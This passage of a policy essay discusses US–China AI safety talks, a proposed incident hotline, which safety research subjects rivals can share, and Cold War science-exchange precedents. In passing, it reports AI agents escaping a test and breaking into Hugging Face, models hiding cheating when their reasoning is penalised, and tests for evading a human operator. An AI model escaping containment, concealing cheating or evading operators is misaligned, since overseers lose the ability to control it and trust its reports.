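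It is unclear whether officials also held a working session that month. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due in November, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Neither government appears to have announced any results.

On the public evidence, the two governments have not yet shared any safety findings through their talks. That is a harsh test for a dialogue only a few months old. The two academies did not reach their own agreement until July 1959, eighteen months after the Lacy–Zarubin agreement. However, Lacy–Zarubin had named the academies to arrange scientific visits, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly given anyone that job for AI.

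The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English-language bulletin from China's state news agency, referred to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but an incident channel will need much more precise definitions.

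### What an incident channel would carry

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the governments have agreed on. Bessent said it would include an emergency hotline, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The article gives runaway agents as an example of the risks the two sides want to discuss.

Most of the details were still open in October. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the state-affiliated account that has warned that safety talks could become a means of containing China, listed them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September. By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff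 the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bucknall and his co-authors had asked for much the same in 2025. They wanted a common definition of an "AI incident", with rules on how serious it must be and who should receive which information. They point out that existing databases rely on news reports and so miss anything that never became public. If a Chinese state outlet and a mostly Western research team both want a shared definition, agreeing on one is probably a realistic first task.

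A lot depends on that definition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A rule covering every escape would have required Washington to alert Beijing, but a rule covering only harm to the other country would not have, unless the agents had reached a Chinese computer. OpenAI and later Google published a warning that penalising a model's written reasoning can hide cheating. Neither rule would cover that warning, because nothing escaped and nobody was hurt, yet a Chinese developer would probably learn more from it than from the break-in. A hotline could therefore work as planned and still leave out most safety findings.

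A government can also pass on only what it knows. An American AI company would first have to tell Washington about an accident, and some companies might report less if they knew that officials might tell Beijing. The World Association of Nuclear Operators instead puts the companies that run reactors in direct contact with each other, and they speak openly because it keeps their reports confidential.

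In 2025, RAND recommended risk management and incident reporting as subjects that would give away less than technical help. That is probably right about leaks. But incident reports were the kind of safety knowledge that moved least readily between the blocs during the Cold War. Moscow kept the explosion at Kyshtym officially secret for about three decades, even though explaining that a cooling system had failed would not have revealed a secret design. The Soviet government wanted to hide an embarrassing accident, and choosing a less technical subject doesn't remove that motive.

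### Which subjects give away the least?

Bucknall and his co-authors examined four areas of technical safety research. For each, they asked whether the work could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

One area is verification, which means checking that a claim about an AI system is true. Another is protocols, or written procedures and good practice, including rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. The answers for the first three areas, in brief:

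| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes AI more capable in general | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Little risk on established topics | Possible, but probably a small addition to what exists |
| Helps the rival more | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Minimal | Less likely, since all partners can use it |
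| Exposes secrets | Possible, for example when inspectors enter a data centre | Avoidable | Possible if it builds on national systems |
| Lets the rival do harm | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance | No direct means, though states may bend standards in their own favour | High, through misuse or backdoors |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier subjects for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise avoiding the last two. One problem with evaluations is that tests for dangerous capabilities can involve information about weapons.

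Two sides can agree to limit what each sees during verification. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without revealing its training methods. To guard against hidden flaws in the checking tools, Bucknall and his co-authors suggest developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

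Cold War history offers some support for starting with verification. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites six years before Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange information on warhead safety. Russia's troubles were a large part of the reason for that agreement, but scientists who had already worked at each other's sites were better placed to begin the exchange.

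The ratings measure risk, though, and Bucknall and his co-authors leave benefits for later research. Protocols score well on risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, so a meeting about them won't transfer many new findings. It would mainly let each side compare existing procedures. Several Western companies have published safety frameworks, and a think tank under China's industry ministry has published voluntary commitments that leading Chinese developers signed. Verification could be very useful, but methods for proving that software behaves correctly are still far too weak for language models and complex agents.

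Sheehan, by contrast, thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as deliberately evading a human operator, could be one of the most valuable results of contact. Abiri also wants the next talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The disagreement with Bucknall's ranking shrinks if the two sides discuss how to design a test but keep the questions secret. The idea of nuclear locks crossed the Cold War divide in this way, without a design. But the principle alone was not enough for the Chinese scientists who asked Harold Agnew for help in 1982, and it may not be enough for a laboratory trying to run a difficult test on a new model.

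### Is one side giving something away?

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, while the two shared information about new threats and ways of detecting them. Bucknall and his colleagues would call this coordination, in which the parties pursue a goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work together. Coordination is easier to start because it doesn't need trust or a treaty. But it is less good at passing on tacit knowledge, because people working in parallel rarely work side by side in a laboratory.

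Critics of the Cold War exchanges complained that Americans supplied the knowledge and the Soviets collected it, and the same complaint could easily be made about AI. Sheehan accepts that technical research on the safety of advanced AI has deeper roots in the United States, but he argues that a disaster caused by a Chinese system could spread to America and that Chinese researchers may well make some of the next advances. He also thinks Americans could learn from Chinese regulators, though he would not copy their whole system. The regulators require companies to register and test models, and have written rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots.

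The American academy's 1977 panel could defend the Soviet exchanges in a similar way more easily because most of the work they involved was basic research with little military use.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports another reply from former American officials, who say the talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it could make the talks less useful. If Americans attend to find Chinese weaknesses, the Chinese participants have a good reason to describe fewer of them, including the model weaknesses that safety findings are about.

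Sheehan asks less of dialogues. He thinks they often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't prove that anyone will act. Hecker's visits to China support this. By 1994 he and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads depended on strict handling rules, which they would not have learned from a public speech. But Hecker ran a weapons laboratory and was talking to weapons designers. A trade negotiator could not have reached that conclusion, and probably couldn't tell whether a Chinese company tests its models properly.

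Sheehan's firmest view is that the United States should walk away if China offers more safety only in return for looser chip controls. He thinks developers won't make real progress on a hard problem if they work on it only as a half-hearted concession. But the governments have put their dialogue inside trade talks, where bargaining is normal. In November the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met, and AsiaOne reports that a tariff truce may depend on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. Bessent insists that the agreement on military decisions has nothing to do with competition, and there is no public sign that either government has traded safety for chips.

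Links to wider diplomacy both helped and hurt Cold War science. The environmental agreement of 1972 came out of a summit, and scientists could hardly have entered closed areas without approval at that level. But the State Department also held up technical visits to win concessions on cultural ones. When the general exchange agreement lapsed in 1980, academy visits continued because the academies had their own agreement. An AI dialogue without its own agreement could end because of an unrelated trade dispute.

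### What the present channels lack

| Channel | Closest precedent | What helped the precedent | What is missing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Pugwash conferences | Respected scientists who could take an idea home to officials | Engineers from the companies that hold many findings, and long visits |
| Singapore Consensus | International Geophysical Year | A shared plan, with observations for each country to make | Tasks and money for each country |
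| Government dialogue | Lacy–Zarubin agreement | Approval at the top, then academies with staff, quotas and a budget | A scientific body to arrange the exchange |
| Incident channel | World Association of Nuclear Operators | Direct contact between operators, confidential reports, inspections by colleagues | A definition of an incident, and a role for companies |

The government dialogue has political approval, but scientists aren't in charge of it. The International Dialogues involve scientists but can't issue visas. Governments could address both problems by authorising a scientific body to run its own exchange, much as they did in 1958.

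Dialogues would need staff and money as well as goodwill. Budget cuts had reduced the American and Soviet academies' exchanges to 50 person-months in each direction by the early 1980s. Even 50 person-months would let 25 researchers from each country spend two months in the other, and they could then show their colleagues how to read circuit diagrams or repeat a training run. Companies would probably refuse to let a rival's researchers in, so the visitors would have to go to universities and independent institutes, where they would learn less about the largest models.

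### Singapore and other go-betweens

Researchers who can't visit each other's countries may be able to meet in a third one. The American Charles Kennel and the Soviet Roald Sagdeev worked together on shock waves in Italy. Third parties also helped rivals believe each other's results. British physicists confirmed the temperature of the Soviet fusion machine, and the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann to examine the Soviet polio trials.

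Singapore could do both jobs. It hosted the 2025 conference, and its AI Verify Foundation makes testing software called Project Moonshot. An international network of government safety institutes used Moonshot and a British tool called Inspect in a trial of joint testing, though China was not among the network's founding members. Bucknall and his co-authors think general testing software like this probably exposes few secrets. American and Chinese teams could run their own private questions through the same program and compare only the scores, or let Singaporean testers confirm a result the other side doubted.

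Americans may question how neutral Singapore is, since its AI research moved towards China and away from the United States between 2000 and 2021. According to AsiaOne, America's November chip restrictions also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. A Chinese visitor in Singapore could still run experiments on a small open-weight model, but might not be allowed to use the chips needed for a large one.

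Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in AI talks, while Trump has said he opposes strong rules to control the technology. With progress slow in Washington, California state senator Jerry McNerney told the same outlet that his state could go first, building trust and rules that others might adopt later. Many leading American companies are based there, so a state rule on reporting accidents could make more accidents public, and Chinese developers could read about them without any dialogue. But California can't issue visas or relax export controls, so it could do little for researchers who need to work together.
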